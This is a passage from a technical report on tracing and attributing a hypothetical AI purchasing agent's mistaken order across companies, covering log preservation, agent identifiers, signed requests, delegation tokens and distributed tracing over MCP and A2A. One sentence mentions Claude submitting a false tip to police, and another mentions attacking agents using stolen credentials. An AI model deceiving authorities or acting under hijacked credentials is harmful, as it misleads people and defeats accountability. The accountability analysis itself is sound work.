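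The buyer's agent would probably not count as high-risk even after those dates. Where the rule does apply, it does not specify log fields for tool calls, memory or delegation, so a company could keep its logs for six months and still lack the entry an investigator needs.

### The buyer's preservation request

The buyer should first stop deletion in its own systems and copy its agent's logs, instructions, code version and settings. It can then write to the three companies it has contracts with and ask them to preserve their records. The letter to the router should go out at once, because the router has to pass the request on to the model host.

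The host may refuse to keep the text longer. OpenAI extends its 30 days if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs the logs to protect its services or other people from harm, and a surplus of crates is unlikely to meet either condition. Anthropic also makes an exception "when you and we have agreed otherwise", which leaves room to negotiate. If a host refuses and the sum is large, the buyer's lawyers may have to seek a court order before the host deletes the text.

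Each recipient gets the general part of the letter below and only its own paragraph, so that the supplier does not learn about the stock tool and the tool's operator does not learn about the supplier.

> **Please keep your records relating to our order of [date].** At [time] UTC on [date], our purchasing agent ordered 100 pallets of goods when we needed 100 crates. We do not yet know why, and we are not claiming that you made a mistake. Please stop all deletion of the records listed below, including automatic deletion, for 90 days, or until we release them in writing if that is sooner. Unless we name another period, we mean records from 18:00 UTC on the day before the order to 18:00 UTC on the day of the order. You do not need to send them yet. By tomorrow evening, please tell us which of these records you hold, when you would normally delete each one, and which you have already deleted or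 never made. Please also send us a digest of each file you set aside and say how you computed it. If you are the router, please keep every request from account [number], with its identifier, times and errors, the model we asked for and the model that answered; our fallback settings and your routing rules as they then stood; and any prompts and responses you hold. Please also forward this request today to the company that ran the models, with the identifiers it needs to find our requests, and ask it to keep the inputs, outputs, any reasoning text, and the exact model versions and their settings. If you are the stock-tool operator, please keep every call that used our key ending in [characters], and your full answers with all their fields; the last answer you gave us before this period; the tool's description and answer format before and after any change; and a record of each change with the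 time it took effect. If you are the supplier, please keep order [number] as your systems received it, and all your replies; any check of the quantity; a list of the agents that handled the order, including temporary ones, with their versions and instructions; and the identifier of the credential that our agent used, but not the credential itself.

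## Identifying the agent and the party behind it

Once the companies have stopped deleting records, the investigator has to find out whom the entries describe. In the invented purchasing error, the supplier's server might have logged the order for 100 pallets like this:

```
2026-10-13 08:02:40 UTC | 203.0.113.24 | POST /orders | 201 | purchasing-agent/3.1 | key ...c41e
```

The log line contains the time, the sender's network address, the action, a code indicating success, the name of the calling program and the last characters of its key. Tracing this information to a responsible party can take six steps.

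| Link | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | A machine using that address sent the order | Who was renting or sharing the machine |
| Account or key | The sender had a key that the supplier had issued to the buyer | Whether the buyer's agent or somebody else used it |
| Delegated token | An issuer permitted a named agent to act for a named party | Whether that party wanted this particular order |
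| Agent instance | Which run of the agent sent the order | Whether an attacker had hijacked that run |
| Deployer | Which organization ran the agent and should have its full logs | Whether it ran the agent for itself or for a customer |
| Principal | On whose authority the agent acted | Whether the order stayed within that authority |

An IP address is weak evidence of who is behind an agent, because cloud companies own many addresses and rent them out, and little ties an address to the firm renting it (Meunier and Major, 2026, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*). The program name is even weaker evidence, because any sender can copy it.

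A key is better, but *Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards agency NIST, warns that a static key does not prove identity, since any person or service that obtains it can use it. The supplier can at least look up which customer received the key and call that customer. The Philadelphia police presumably had no key to look up when Claude submitted its false tip, because their form was open to the public.

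For the purchasing error, the key is enough to identify the buyer. But if several of the buyer's agents share that key, the supplier cannot tell which agent placed the order or for which employee.

### An identifier with attributes

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed agent identifiers, which an agent would present to the services it uses. The identifiers are meant to make it easier to learn where AI agents are working and for whom.

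*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an ID as a container for an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are any useful facts about the agent. It compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. It tentatively suggests attributes such as a system card (a document describing the system), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this agent or were created by it.

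Their suggested ID refers to an *instance*, roughly one user's session with a system. Two instances of the same system can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or because somebody hijacked one of them. The ID has one part for the system and one for the instance. In the purchasing error, the supplier could use the system part to look for other odd orders from the same software, and the buyer could use the instance part to find the right run in its logs.

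Chan and colleagues also want the system part of the agent's ID to change whenever the underlying model changes. That is awkward for a buyer that uses a router. When the fallback model took over mid-task that morning, the buyer's software would have had to read the model's name in the response and correct the ID before placing the order.

Not everyone needs to see every attribute. Services, users and other agents would receive the ID when they deal with the agent, while auditors and regulators could get it later from records. A deployer might show the user's identity only to the authorities.

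An attacker could tamper with an agent's ID, forge one in another company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues call an ID scheme verifiable if it resists all three attacks. A verifiable ID may still be inaccurate. They note that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes *identity binding*, which means checking the legal identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The link need not be public, just as a stranger can read a license plate but needs the registry to find the owner. The paper also explains that existing credentials fall short because an access token for one service cannot show that the same agent was active at another, or connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

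### Signed web requests

A sender creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. HTTP Message Signatures is a standard for signing web requests this way. Meunier and Major describe Web Bot Auth, which adapts the standard for automated senders.

The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request and includes that address. The receiving server fetches the keys, checks the signature, and can then log the address as a verified name for the sender. The two sides need no earlier relationship, as they would if the supplier issued a key to each customer.

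A valid signature proves that somebody holding one of the published keys signed certain parts of the request, but not who operates the agent or whether anyone authorized the request. At a minimum, the draft requires the agent to sign the name of the receiving site but not the page, the action or the content, so anyone who observes such a signature can reuse it at that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. To protect the content, the agent has to add a hash of it and sign the hash too. Otherwise, the supplier could have a valid signature from the buyer's agent and still be unable to prove that the agent had asked for 100 pallets.

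Investigators should also ask how the server found the key. A server that looks up keys without checking which address published them can attribute a request to the wrong company, and that company has no way of noticing. Operators remove old keys from their published lists, so a supplier can recheck a signature months later only if it saved the public key with the signed request.

Sometimes two parties sign a request. In one of the draft's examples, an agent signs a request and sends it through a remote browser, which adds its own signature covering the agent's. The browser's signature records that it forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorized the browser to act for it. The draft leaves delegation to other standards.

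### A delegation token for the order

OAuth is a widely used family of standards for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. According to *AI Identity* (2026), if companies apply OAuth to agents unchanged, either the agent presents the user's own token and looks exactly like the user, or the company gives the agent a broad, permanent key.

Token exchange avoids this. The agent sends an authorization server its own credential together with the user's token and receives a new token that names the two separately. Had the buyer used this method, the token for the order might have read as follows once decoded:

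```json
{
  "iss": "auth.buyer.example",
  "sub": "employee-2207",
  "act": { "sub": "buyer.example/purchasing-agent/run-4821" },
  "aud": "orders.supplier.example",
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "iat": 1791878400,
  "exp": 1791879000,
  "jti": "tok-93f1a7"
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the buyer's authorization server, and the subject (`sub`) is a code for the purchasing manager. The actor (`act`) identifies the agent and the particular run. Only the supplier's order system (`aud`, the audience) should accept the token, and only for creating orders. The two long numbers count seconds since the start of 1970 and give a lifetime from 08:00 to 08:10 UTC. The last field is the token's identifier, which the supplier can log in place of the token. The full token also carries the issuer's signature, which protects these fields against changes.

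With the token, the supplier could trace its log line to one run of one agent, and from there to the buyer. The token would also show that the buyer's server had permitted that run to place orders. But its scope contains no quantity, so it allows an order for 100 pallets as well as one for 10. The actor's name does not identify the model either. It resembles names in SPIFFE, a format for identifying running software. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPIFFE attests which machine or container is running, not which model.

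If the purchasing agent had passed the order to a helper agent, the `act` field would identify the helper as the actor, and a second `act` field nested inside it would identify the purchasing agent. Under the token-exchange standard, inner actors are a record of earlier steps, and access decisions are based on the outermost actor.

*AI Identity* says token exchange lets a receiving server verify the full delegation chain. That seems right inside one company, but across five companies the server would have to trust every issuer and understand every format. The paper also reports that NIST and industry guidelines both identify the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as a gap that blocks adoption.

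*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) argues that an audit has to link intent, delegation, authorization and execution. The token above covers delegation and authorization, and the supplier's log covers execution. Neither contains the buyer's intent, which was to replace 100 missing crates.

### Agent cards, decentralized identifiers and payment mandates

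An A2A agent shows its callers a card that advertises what it can do, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Operators can sign their cards, and a valid signature shows that the key's holder vouched for the text and that nobody has changed it since. If the supplier's signed card listed pallets as the unit for orders, the buyer could not easily deny that its agent had access to this information. The card would be much weaker evidence of which agent took the order, because it describes a service rather than a particular run.

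A decentralized identifier is a name that its owner creates from a public key, without a central registrar. It leads to a document with the owner's public keys, and the owner proves control of the identifier by signing with the matching private key. Auditors or employers can attach signed statements about the owner, called verifiable credentials. This is useful when neither company trusts the other's login system. But *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that such an identifier does not by itself verify legal authority to act, or show that nobody has modified the agent since it received its credentials. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers at negligible cost, so they propose adding a signed link to a responsible human and fingerprints of the model and its behavior.

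Payment mandates come closest to recording what somebody wanted. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a user signs a mandate, and the agent presents it to payment services as proof of that user's intent. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), a hash binds the mandate to the contents of a transaction. If the purchasing manager had signed a mandate for 100 crates, a service could have caught the error before payment by comparing the mandate with the order.

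If the manager had instead signed a mandate for 100 pallets without noticing the unit, the signature would prove that the manager approved the mandate but not that they understood it. NIST warns of this as "consent fatigue", in which agents ask for permission so often that people click "allow" out of habit.

### What is in use in 2026

Many deployments use none of these methods. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their personal or company credentials, and that developers often give agents long-lived keys because this is the fastest way to get them working. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that current practices frequently violate basic security principles. An investigator in late 2026 is therefore more likely to find a shared key than a delegation token.

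Signed requests are in use. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, recognizes registered agents through its Verified bots program and supports cryptographic signatures through Signed agents. In their draft, Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, list 11 public implementations for senders and three for servers. These counts don't measure how many agents use the software, and Meunier and Major acknowledge that most web requests carry no signature.

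The payment industry has several schemes besides AP2. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants, and OpenAI and Stripe have a protocol that standardizes checkout by agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that MCP now identifies clients by a web address they control, and that an extension lets agents have their own credentials. A stock-tool operator that adopts these features no longer has to rely on the application name in a call.

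NIST's work on agent identity is still at an early stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked for comments on a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. According to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper received over 600 formal responses, and NIST plans to go ahead with a demonstration.

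The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has made more progress. Its Web Bot Auth group has adopted the request-signing draft, which is not yet a standard. In September another group adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft that explains how to apply existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. The same group's format for software credentials was in its final round of comments in July, according to the IETF's meeting notes.

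There are many competing proposals for agent identity and authorization. *AIP* (2026), which proposes verifiable delegation across MCP and A2A, cites several other drafts. In July the IETF declined to set up a group on how agents find one another, despite 12 drafts on the subject (Hayes, *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support*). A widely used format with some gaps would probably help an investigation more than another complete format that only a few companies support.

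### Stolen credentials, sub-agents and missing identifiers

A thief who copies a valid credential looks like its owner. In the July intrusion at Hugging Face, for instance, the attacking agents had working credentials that belonged to somebody else. A similar problem arises without theft when an employee lets an agent work under the employee's account, because the log shows the same name for both.

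The usual reply is to make credentials short-lived and tie them to their holder. The token for the faulty order would expire after ten minutes, and a technique called proof of possession would require anyone using it to sign with a private key, so a thief would need both the token and the key. For payment mandates, *Provable Authority* cites work that enforces single use to stop an attacker from presenting the same mandate again.

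These measures limit how long a stolen credential works and how many people could have used it. They help an investigator only if the issuer logs each token it issues and the services log each token they accept. They do not protect against misuse of the private key. The Web Bot Auth draft has no revocation, so after a theft the operator can only remove the key from its list and wait for other servers to refresh their copies. *Proof-of-Agentness* notes that an ordinary script can also use an agent's identity, so a genuine signature does not prove that a language model took part. Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to treat an ID as the only evidence or as conclusive, since a false ID could lead to an innocent user being accused.

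Sub-agents are harder to trace. In 2024, Chan and colleagues wrote that there was no method for determining when an agent had created another. The paper on IDs gives the hypothetical case of an agent that creates sub-agents at several deployers to make scam calls. A telephone company stores each caller's ID with the record of the call, and the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. According to the paper, the police could probably have traced network addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time.

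Users can also easily avoid the links by copying text from one session into another by hand, or by using a deployer that issues no IDs. With token exchange, a sub-agent that requests its own token gets its own entry in the chain, but if the parent passes on its token instead, only the parent appears in the supplier's log. The IETF's July meeting included talks on recording delegation at each step and on a transaction identifier that works across principals.

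An agent can also present no identifier. Meunier and Major rightly note that a server can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a person, an ordinary program, or somebody with something to hide. Services could demand IDs for risky actions such as large payments. Chan and colleagues favor limited experiments of this kind, in which agents without IDs could still use a service, perhaps at a lower rate. They also want people who run their own agents to be able to obtain an ID easily, so that an ID requirement would not force everybody to use a large provider.

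The law could also encourage identification by placing more of the loss on operators who withhold an identifier, but someone would first have to find them. It could instead hold a service liable for accepting a large order from an unidentified agent. This would be easier to enforce because the service is a known business, but cautious shops might then turn away every agent that someone runs at home. Such a rule seems more reasonable for orders worth thousands than for reading a web page.

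### Identifiers and the tracking of users

An identifier that helps investigators can also help advertisers, because websites could use it to recognize an agent from one visit to the next, much as they do with cookies. An agent that works for one person for months could reveal a great deal about that person. Chan and colleagues add that attackers could steal a deployer's list of users, or governments could force the deployer to hand it over.

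Meunier and Major suggest keys that represent a company or a role instead of a person. This suits the buyer, whose key can represent its purchasing agent, but works less well for personal assistants. A separate key for each assistant identifies its user, but if thousands of assistants share a key, an investigator needs the provider's logs to tell them apart.

In their draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a system in which an agent registers with an organization called an anchor, which might check that the operator is a registered company. A website then learns only that some agent approved by this anchor is visiting. It can limit the number of requests, but it cannot block one particular agent or connect its visits. Not even the anchor can tell which agent visited, so an investigator could not trace the agent through its credential. Rescorla and Barnes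 state that their system does not support auditing, and they accept this to keep websites from discriminating against individual agents. That tradeoff seems acceptable when agents read public pages, but not when they place orders.

A pseudonym that can be linked to a real identity during an inquiry is a compromise between anonymity and identification. Chan and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that knows the real identity and reveals it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. They don't specify who may request the identity or under what conditions, and those rules would largely determine whether users could trust the arrangement.

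The buyer's delegation token already works somewhat like this. The supplier sees only "employee-2207" and does not need a name to investigate the surplus crates. But if the code stays the same for years, the supplier can build a profile of that employee's work. The buyer could use a new code for each token, but would then have to keep the list that connects codes to names for as long as anyone might need to investigate an order.

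## Following one request across organizations

With a delegation token, the supplier can trace its log line to one run of the buyer's agent. The agent may have made dozens of calls to tools and models during that run, and the supplier's log does not show which of them led to the order. To find out, the investigator has to match different organizations' log entries for the same piece of work. Engineers call this method distributed tracing, and it works between companies if all of them cooperate.

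The first system to handle a request gives it a random number, the trace identifier. When that system calls another one, it sends the number along, and the second system does the same with its own calls. Each system saves the number with its records, so investigators can later search for it to find every record of the request.

The method has two well-known predecessors, X-Trace and Dapper. X-Trace, which Rodrigo Fonseca and colleagues at Berkeley published in 2007, passed an identifier between organizations and left each in control of its own records. Dapper, which Google described in 2010, popularized the spans and trees that tracing tools still use. Google ran both ends of nearly every call that Dapper traced, so it could largely ignore the problem of tracing across organizations.

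### Decoding a trace identifier

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the consortium that sets many web standards, defines how one system passes the identifier to the next. The caller adds a header (a labeled line that accompanies a web request) called `traceparent`. The buyer's agent might call the stock tool with this one, which uses the numbers from W3C's own example:

```
traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
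```

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| version | `00` | The version of the format |
| trace-id | `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | The trace identifier, which stays the same throughout the trace |
| parent-id | `b7ad6b7169203331` | The caller's number for the operation that made this call |
| trace-flags | `01` | Eight on-off switches, of which the last is on: the caller may have recorded this request |

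The trace identifier has 16 bytes, each written as two characters. If software generates the bytes randomly, two unrelated requests will practically never get the same identifier by chance. An investigator who finds the same identifier on two unrelated requests should suspect that some program reused or copied it.

The stock tool keeps the trace identifier and gives its own operation a new number. It records the buyer's number as the parent of that operation, and puts its own number in the parent field of any calls it makes. If all five organizations did this, the purchasing error would produce the following tree, with the operation numbers shortened to two characters:

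```
a1  buyer: restock goods
├── b2  buyer: call the stock tool
│   └── c3  tool operator: report the shortage
├── d4  buyer: ask a model what to order
│   └── e5  router: choose a model
│       ├── f6  model host: usual model, error
│       └── a7  model host: fallback model, answer
└── b8  buyer: send the order
    └── c9  supplier: accept the order
```

The buyer holds four of these nine spans, and the other companies hold the rest. The investigator can use each outside span's parent number to place it in the trace. For example, the supplier's c9 has b8 as its parent, so it belongs under the buyer's order.

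If the router hands over no records, the model host's two spans still have e5 as their parent. None of the other companies has a span with that ID, so the investigator can tell that another system handled the request in between. But W3C allows a simple go-between to pass the header on unchanged. In that case, the host's spans would have d4 as their parent, and the router would not appear in the tree.

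The tree shows which operation called which, but not what information led to a decision. The answer from the stock tool went into the request to the model, yet the tree shows b2 and d4 only as siblings under a1. The investigator needs the text of the request to show that the model received "100 crates".

Two more headers can travel with `traceparent`. The first, `tracestate`, holds data for particular tracing products, such as a product's own ID for the parent operation. Each product adds its entry on the left, so the leftmost entry belongs to the product that last updated the trace. A product that handles the request twice must overwrite its first entry, so the entries are not a complete record of the request's path.

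The other header, `baggage`, holds whatever facts the application's developers choose, such as a customer number. Kube Agentic Networking, a group working on agents in Kubernetes (software for running programs on many machines), proposes using it to carry the identifier of the user who delegated authority to the agent. That would save an investigator much work, but every company that receives the header can read it.

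### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

The trace identifier joins spans, but two companies also need to understand what each other's spans contain. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines common names for what spans record. The operation name is `invoke_agent` for running an agent, `execute_tool` for using a tool and `chat` for a conversation with a model. A span can also include the agent's name and version, a conversation ID, and the names of the model requested and the model that responded.

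Recording the text of messages and instructions is opt-in. With the default settings, the buyer's trace would show calls to the stock tool, a model and the supplier, but probably neither "100 crates" nor "100 pallets". This default is reasonable for everyday monitoring, since the text may be confidential, but a company whose agent spends money should save the text elsewhere under the same trace identifier.

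OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are unfinished. The project labels them "Development", and they had no names for MCP operations until version 1.39, according to a version history by the database company Greptime (2026). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that this repository had no official release as of August 21.

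Field names also change between versions. Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions replaced `gen_ai.system`, the field for the model provider, with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry asks tools that already use older names to keep them by default, to avoid breaking their users' software, so two companies can both follow the conventions and still label the same fact differently. Investigators can match the labels with a translation table, but that won't recover a missing identifier.

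### How MCP and A2A carry the identifier

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) puts trace information inside the message, in a field for additional data called `_meta`. It does this because an agent and a tool server on the same machine can exchange messages without HTTP headers, and over the web several tool calls may share a connection. SEP-414, a finalized proposal on the MCP site, documents three keys for trace information: `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. Most other `_meta` keys that the protocol defines have a prefix, but these three don't, so that they stay compatible with software that already used them.

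In shortened form, the buyer's call to the stock tool could look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_shortage",
    "arguments": { "item": "A-17" },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01"
    }
  }
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) shows that the July version of the protocol reserves the same three keys. The protocol fixes the format of their values but does not require anyone to send them, so whether they are present depends on the software at both ends. According to the agent toolkit Strands Agents, version 2 of the official Python package for MCP passes trace context on automatically, while version 1 needs patches. The official Ruby package guarantees only that the keys arrive unchanged, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*.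 An investigator should therefore ask the stock-tool operator which package and version its server was running, and whether the server saved the value it received.

For agents that talk to each other, A2A recommends that both sides take part in tracing and pass the trace identifiers in the standard HTTP headers. The monitoring vendor Splunk instead sends them in the metadata of the A2A message. An extension by Aion makes headers the preferred place but permits metadata if the sender cannot set headers. If the buyer's software writes the identifier into the metadata and the supplier's software reads only the headers, the supplier will start a new trace even though both companies support tracing.

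Aion's extension also works in only one direction. The supplier receives the buyer's identifier but sends no trace information back. If the supplier starts a new trace, the buyer never learns its identifier, so only the supplier can connect the two traces.

### Where the chain breaks

A tracing system can lose a request's identifier whenever the request passes from one organization to another. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) says that traces "often" break because the identifier is lost or because a system restarts the trace.

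Trace identifiers are often lost at gateways. Portkey's gateway, which sits between agents and MCP servers, doesn't forward headers such as trace identifiers unless the customer sets up forwarding, according to its documentation. Other gateways build a new message from the contents of the incoming one, losing the original headers.

IBM's ContextForge gateway deliberately leaves out the trace context, including the identifier, when it reuses a connection to an MCP server. According to IBM's *OpenTelemetry Integration*, reusing connections makes calls 10 to 20 times faster, but a connection keeps the headers it started with, so every later request would carry the first request's identifier. Leaving it out is the right choice if speed matters more than a complete trace, because an investigator can usually see that a trace is incomplete, whereas a wrong identifier would attach one customer's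 request to another customer's trace.

A supplier might put incoming orders in a message queue and process them in batches an hour later. The connections the orders arrived on will have closed by then, so the identifier has to be saved with each order. Even then, one batch may contain orders from 50 traces, and a span can have only one parent. OpenTelemetry therefore provides links, which connect a span to any number of other spans without making them its parents. An investigator who follows only parent numbers will miss these connections.

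Some services deliberately start a new trace at their border. W3C permits this for privacy, since a service that receives several requests with the same trace identifier can tell that they belong to one transaction. W3C calls the risk "theoretical rather than practical" and asks companies to restart traces as rarely as possible. But the risk seems practical for purchasing agents. If a buyer's agent asked three suppliers for quotes under one identifier, the suppliers could compare identifiers and find out that they were bidding for the same order. The buyer could use a separate identifier for each supplier and keep a list of which ones belong together. Restarting a trace does little harm to an investigation if the company that does it records both the old and new identifiers.

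`traceparent` also does not prove who wrote it. Any caller can invent an identifier or copy one it has seen. W3C warns that an attacker could flood a service with requests under the same forged identifier and make the service's monitoring data useless. A party to a dispute could also write the right identifier into a record of something that never happened, although signed records make this harder. A shared identifier is a good reason to compare two records, but investigators should also check that the times, amounts and accounts agree.

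Baggage disappears more often than the trace identifier because companies have better reasons to withhold it. IBM's ContextForge gateway ignores baggage by default. Even when a customer turns it on, the gateway sends outside servers `traceparent` but not the baggage, unless the customer changes a further setting. IBM wants to avoid leaking customers' and users' details to third parties. An investigator loses little, since the gateway records the baggage on its own spans, where its operator can find it by the trace identifier. But a buyer that puts its order reference only in the baggage cannot count on the supplier receiving it.

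### How many traces are complete

The purchasing error has four borders: between the buyer and the stock tool, the buyer and the router, the router and the model host, and the buyer and the supplier. If the supplier's agent uses a model from another company, that makes a fifth. Suppose that each border passes the identifier on with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all five do is

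0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

so the whole chain survives only 59% of the time. To raise this to 90%, each border would have to work about 98% of the time.

In practice, a gateway that drops the header from one request probably drops it from all of them, so the 59% is better understood as a share of differently built chains than as the odds for one buyer's next order. A buyer can find out which kind of chain it has by sending a test order and asking each partner whether the identifier arrived. A break affects only the branch behind it. If the router drops the header, the investigator can't trace the request to the model host but can still link the buyer's order to the supplier's acceptance.

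Many companies also record only a sample of their traces, because recording all of them would cost too much. Google's first production version of Dapper kept about one in 1,024. If four organizations each keep a random 10% and choose independently, the share of traces that all four have kept is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. Each organization has a tenth of its traces, but hardly any of them match.

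The four organizations can avoid this by using the trace identifier to decide which traces to keep. Each organization reads the last part of the identifier as a number and keeps the trace if that number falls in the lowest tenth of the range. All four then make the same choice without communicating, and one trace in ten is complete. This works only if that part of the identifier is random. Sundaram, in comments on the next version of Trace Context, explains that a new flag will indicate to recipients that at least the last seven bytes are random. If one organization can keep only 1% of traces, the share of complete traces falls to 1%, since the others also keep the traces it keeps.

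The organizations could instead follow the flag at the end of `traceparent`, which indicates whether the caller may have recorded the request. W3C treats this flag as a recommendation because the caller may have a bug or bad intentions, or the recipient may be too busy to record every request that the caller records.

Keeping one trace in ten is enough to measure how fast a service runs, but the trace of any particular order will probably be missing. Some tools wait until a request has finished and keep its trace only if it failed or took unusually long, but the faulty order succeeded quickly everywhere except at the router, where the usual model returned an error. A better rule for purchasing agents would be to keep the trace of every order. Agents place far fewer orders than they make calls, so this should not take much storage.

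### Exchanging the records

Even when the set of spans is complete and every span carries the same identifier, the buyer cannot see the other four companies' records. Each company can search its own records for the identifier, but someone has to ask for the results, and the company has to agree to share them.

Organizations can all send their spans to a common store. Openlayer, another monitoring company, describes how two A2A agents that both export to its service produce a single trace, from the user's request to the second agent's calls to models and tools. This works well if one organization runs all the agents, or if a marketplace makes it a condition of joining. Five companies without a common contract seem unlikely to agree to it, because each would have to let the others, or at least the store's operator, see how much business it does and with whom.

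The companies could also keep their own spans and answer requests about individual traces, much as X-Trace proposed. The buyer would send the identifier to the stock-tool operator, the router and the supplier, and the router would forward it to the model host. Each would return the matching spans, if necessary without message text. Because the identifier is random, the request reveals very little. This arrangement suits the purchasing error best because it discloses only one order's records. It depends on terms that the companies should agree on in advance, such as how long each keeps its spans, which fields it will disclose and how quickly it will answer.

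Companies that are competitors or already in a dispute may prefer to send their extracts to a neutral investigator, who joins the extracts and shows each company only the result. This costs more, and the investigator needs enough detail from every company to check the joins.

All of these arrangements need a common file format. The mission of W3C's tracing group includes a format for sharing trace data, but its current charter, which runs to August 2027, doesn't list one among its planned standards. Companies that all use OpenTelemetry can exchange spans in its export format, but others will have to convert their trace data.

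### Joining records without a shared identifier

In late 2026, an investigator will probably find at least one boundary between organizations that no trace identifier crossed. Other values can serve as join keys if they appear in both organizations' records.

| Join key | What it joins in the purchasing error | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | The supplier's order and the buyer's copy of the confirmation | The stock tool, the router and the model host never receive it |
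| Token identifier | The order and the agent run that obtained the token | One token may cover several orders |
| Response identifier | The model's reply as the buyer and the router saved it | The router and the model host may number the same reply differently |
| Payload digest | Any message that both sides saved | Changing a single character changes the digest |
| Time window | Any call and its receipt | Other messages arrive at the same moment |

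A payload digest is a hash of the message's content. As with credentials, the buyer and the supplier can compare digests without showing each other the text. The digests match only if both hash exactly the same bytes. A gateway that reorders the fields of a message will change the digest, so the parties should first agree on a standard layout. Identical messages have identical digests, so two orders for 100 pallets will have the same digest unless each includes its own date or number.

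Digests of short messages are less private than those of long random credentials. Someone who knows the format of an order can hash every quantity from 1 to 1,000 and see which digest matches. The buyer and the supplier can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the hash.

Time windows are the last resort, and it is worth calculating how far to trust them. Say the buyer did not save the order number. Its log shows when the agent sent an order for 100 pallets, and the order should have reached the supplier within a window of 0.2 seconds. The supplier receives 40 messages a second from all its customers. The expected number of other messages in the window is

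40 × 0.2 = 8

so the time alone does not identify the order. But suppose that the messages are all orders, and only one order in 500 is for 100 pallets. The expected number of chance matches is then

8 × 1/500 = 0.016

and if the investigator finds exactly one order for 100 pallets in the window, it is very probably the buyer's.

This result assumes that the window is really that short and that large orders are no more common at that moment than at others. If the two companies' clocks might differ by several seconds, the investigator may need a 10-second window, which would contain about 400 other orders and 0.8 chance matches. The method would then be nearly useless. If many customers' agents restock at eight in the morning and one order in 50 is then for 100 pallets, the chance matches rise from 0.016 to 0.16. The investigator should therefore count such orders at the same time on other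 days instead of using an average for the whole day.

The probability that a match is wrong also depends on how likely the buyer's order was to be in the supplier's log in the first place, so an expected 0.016 chance matches does not make it 1.6%. If there is good reason to think the order is in the log, a single match is almost certainly right. If the investigator is searching the logs of ten suppliers, only one of which received the order, each log has a one-in-ten chance of containing it. A single match in one of these logs, considered on its own, then has about a 13% chance of being a coincidence. An investigator who joins 1,000 orders in this way should expect about 16 chance matches among them.

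In the purchasing error, the buyer and the supplier both have the order number, so they do not need a time window to match their records. The buyer and the stock-tool operator need one if the trace identifier did not reach the operator, because the operator received neither the order number nor the token. The operator can first select the calls that used the buyer's key. Even if the buyer's agents average one call a minute, a 10-second window would contain only about 0.17 other calls, and the item name would exclude most of those.

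## What MCP and A2A messages leave on record

After matching two companies' entries, investigators need to know what the underlying messages contained. If the companies use MCP for tool calls and A2A between agents, those protocols set the messages' format. The current version of MCP is 2026-07-28, named for its release date. A2A's is 1.0, which the project froze on March 12, 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). Both versions changed the format, so an investigator should check which version each message used. Every request under the current MCP version must include the version. A2A clients must send theirs in a header, and a missing header means the older version 0.3.

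### A tool call from discovery to result

The buyer's agent first asks the stock-tool operator's server which tools it offers. The server's answer might include this entry:

```json
{
  "name": "get_shortage",
  "description": "Report how much of an item is missing from stock.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "item": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["item"]
  },
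  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "quantity": { "type": "integer" },
      "unit": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["quantity", "unit"]
  }
}
```

The two schemas define what the tool accepts and returns. On the morning of the purchasing error, the agent then sends this call, shown here without its trace identifier:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
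  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_shortage",
    "arguments": { "item": "A-17" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "purchasing-agent", "version": "3.1"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

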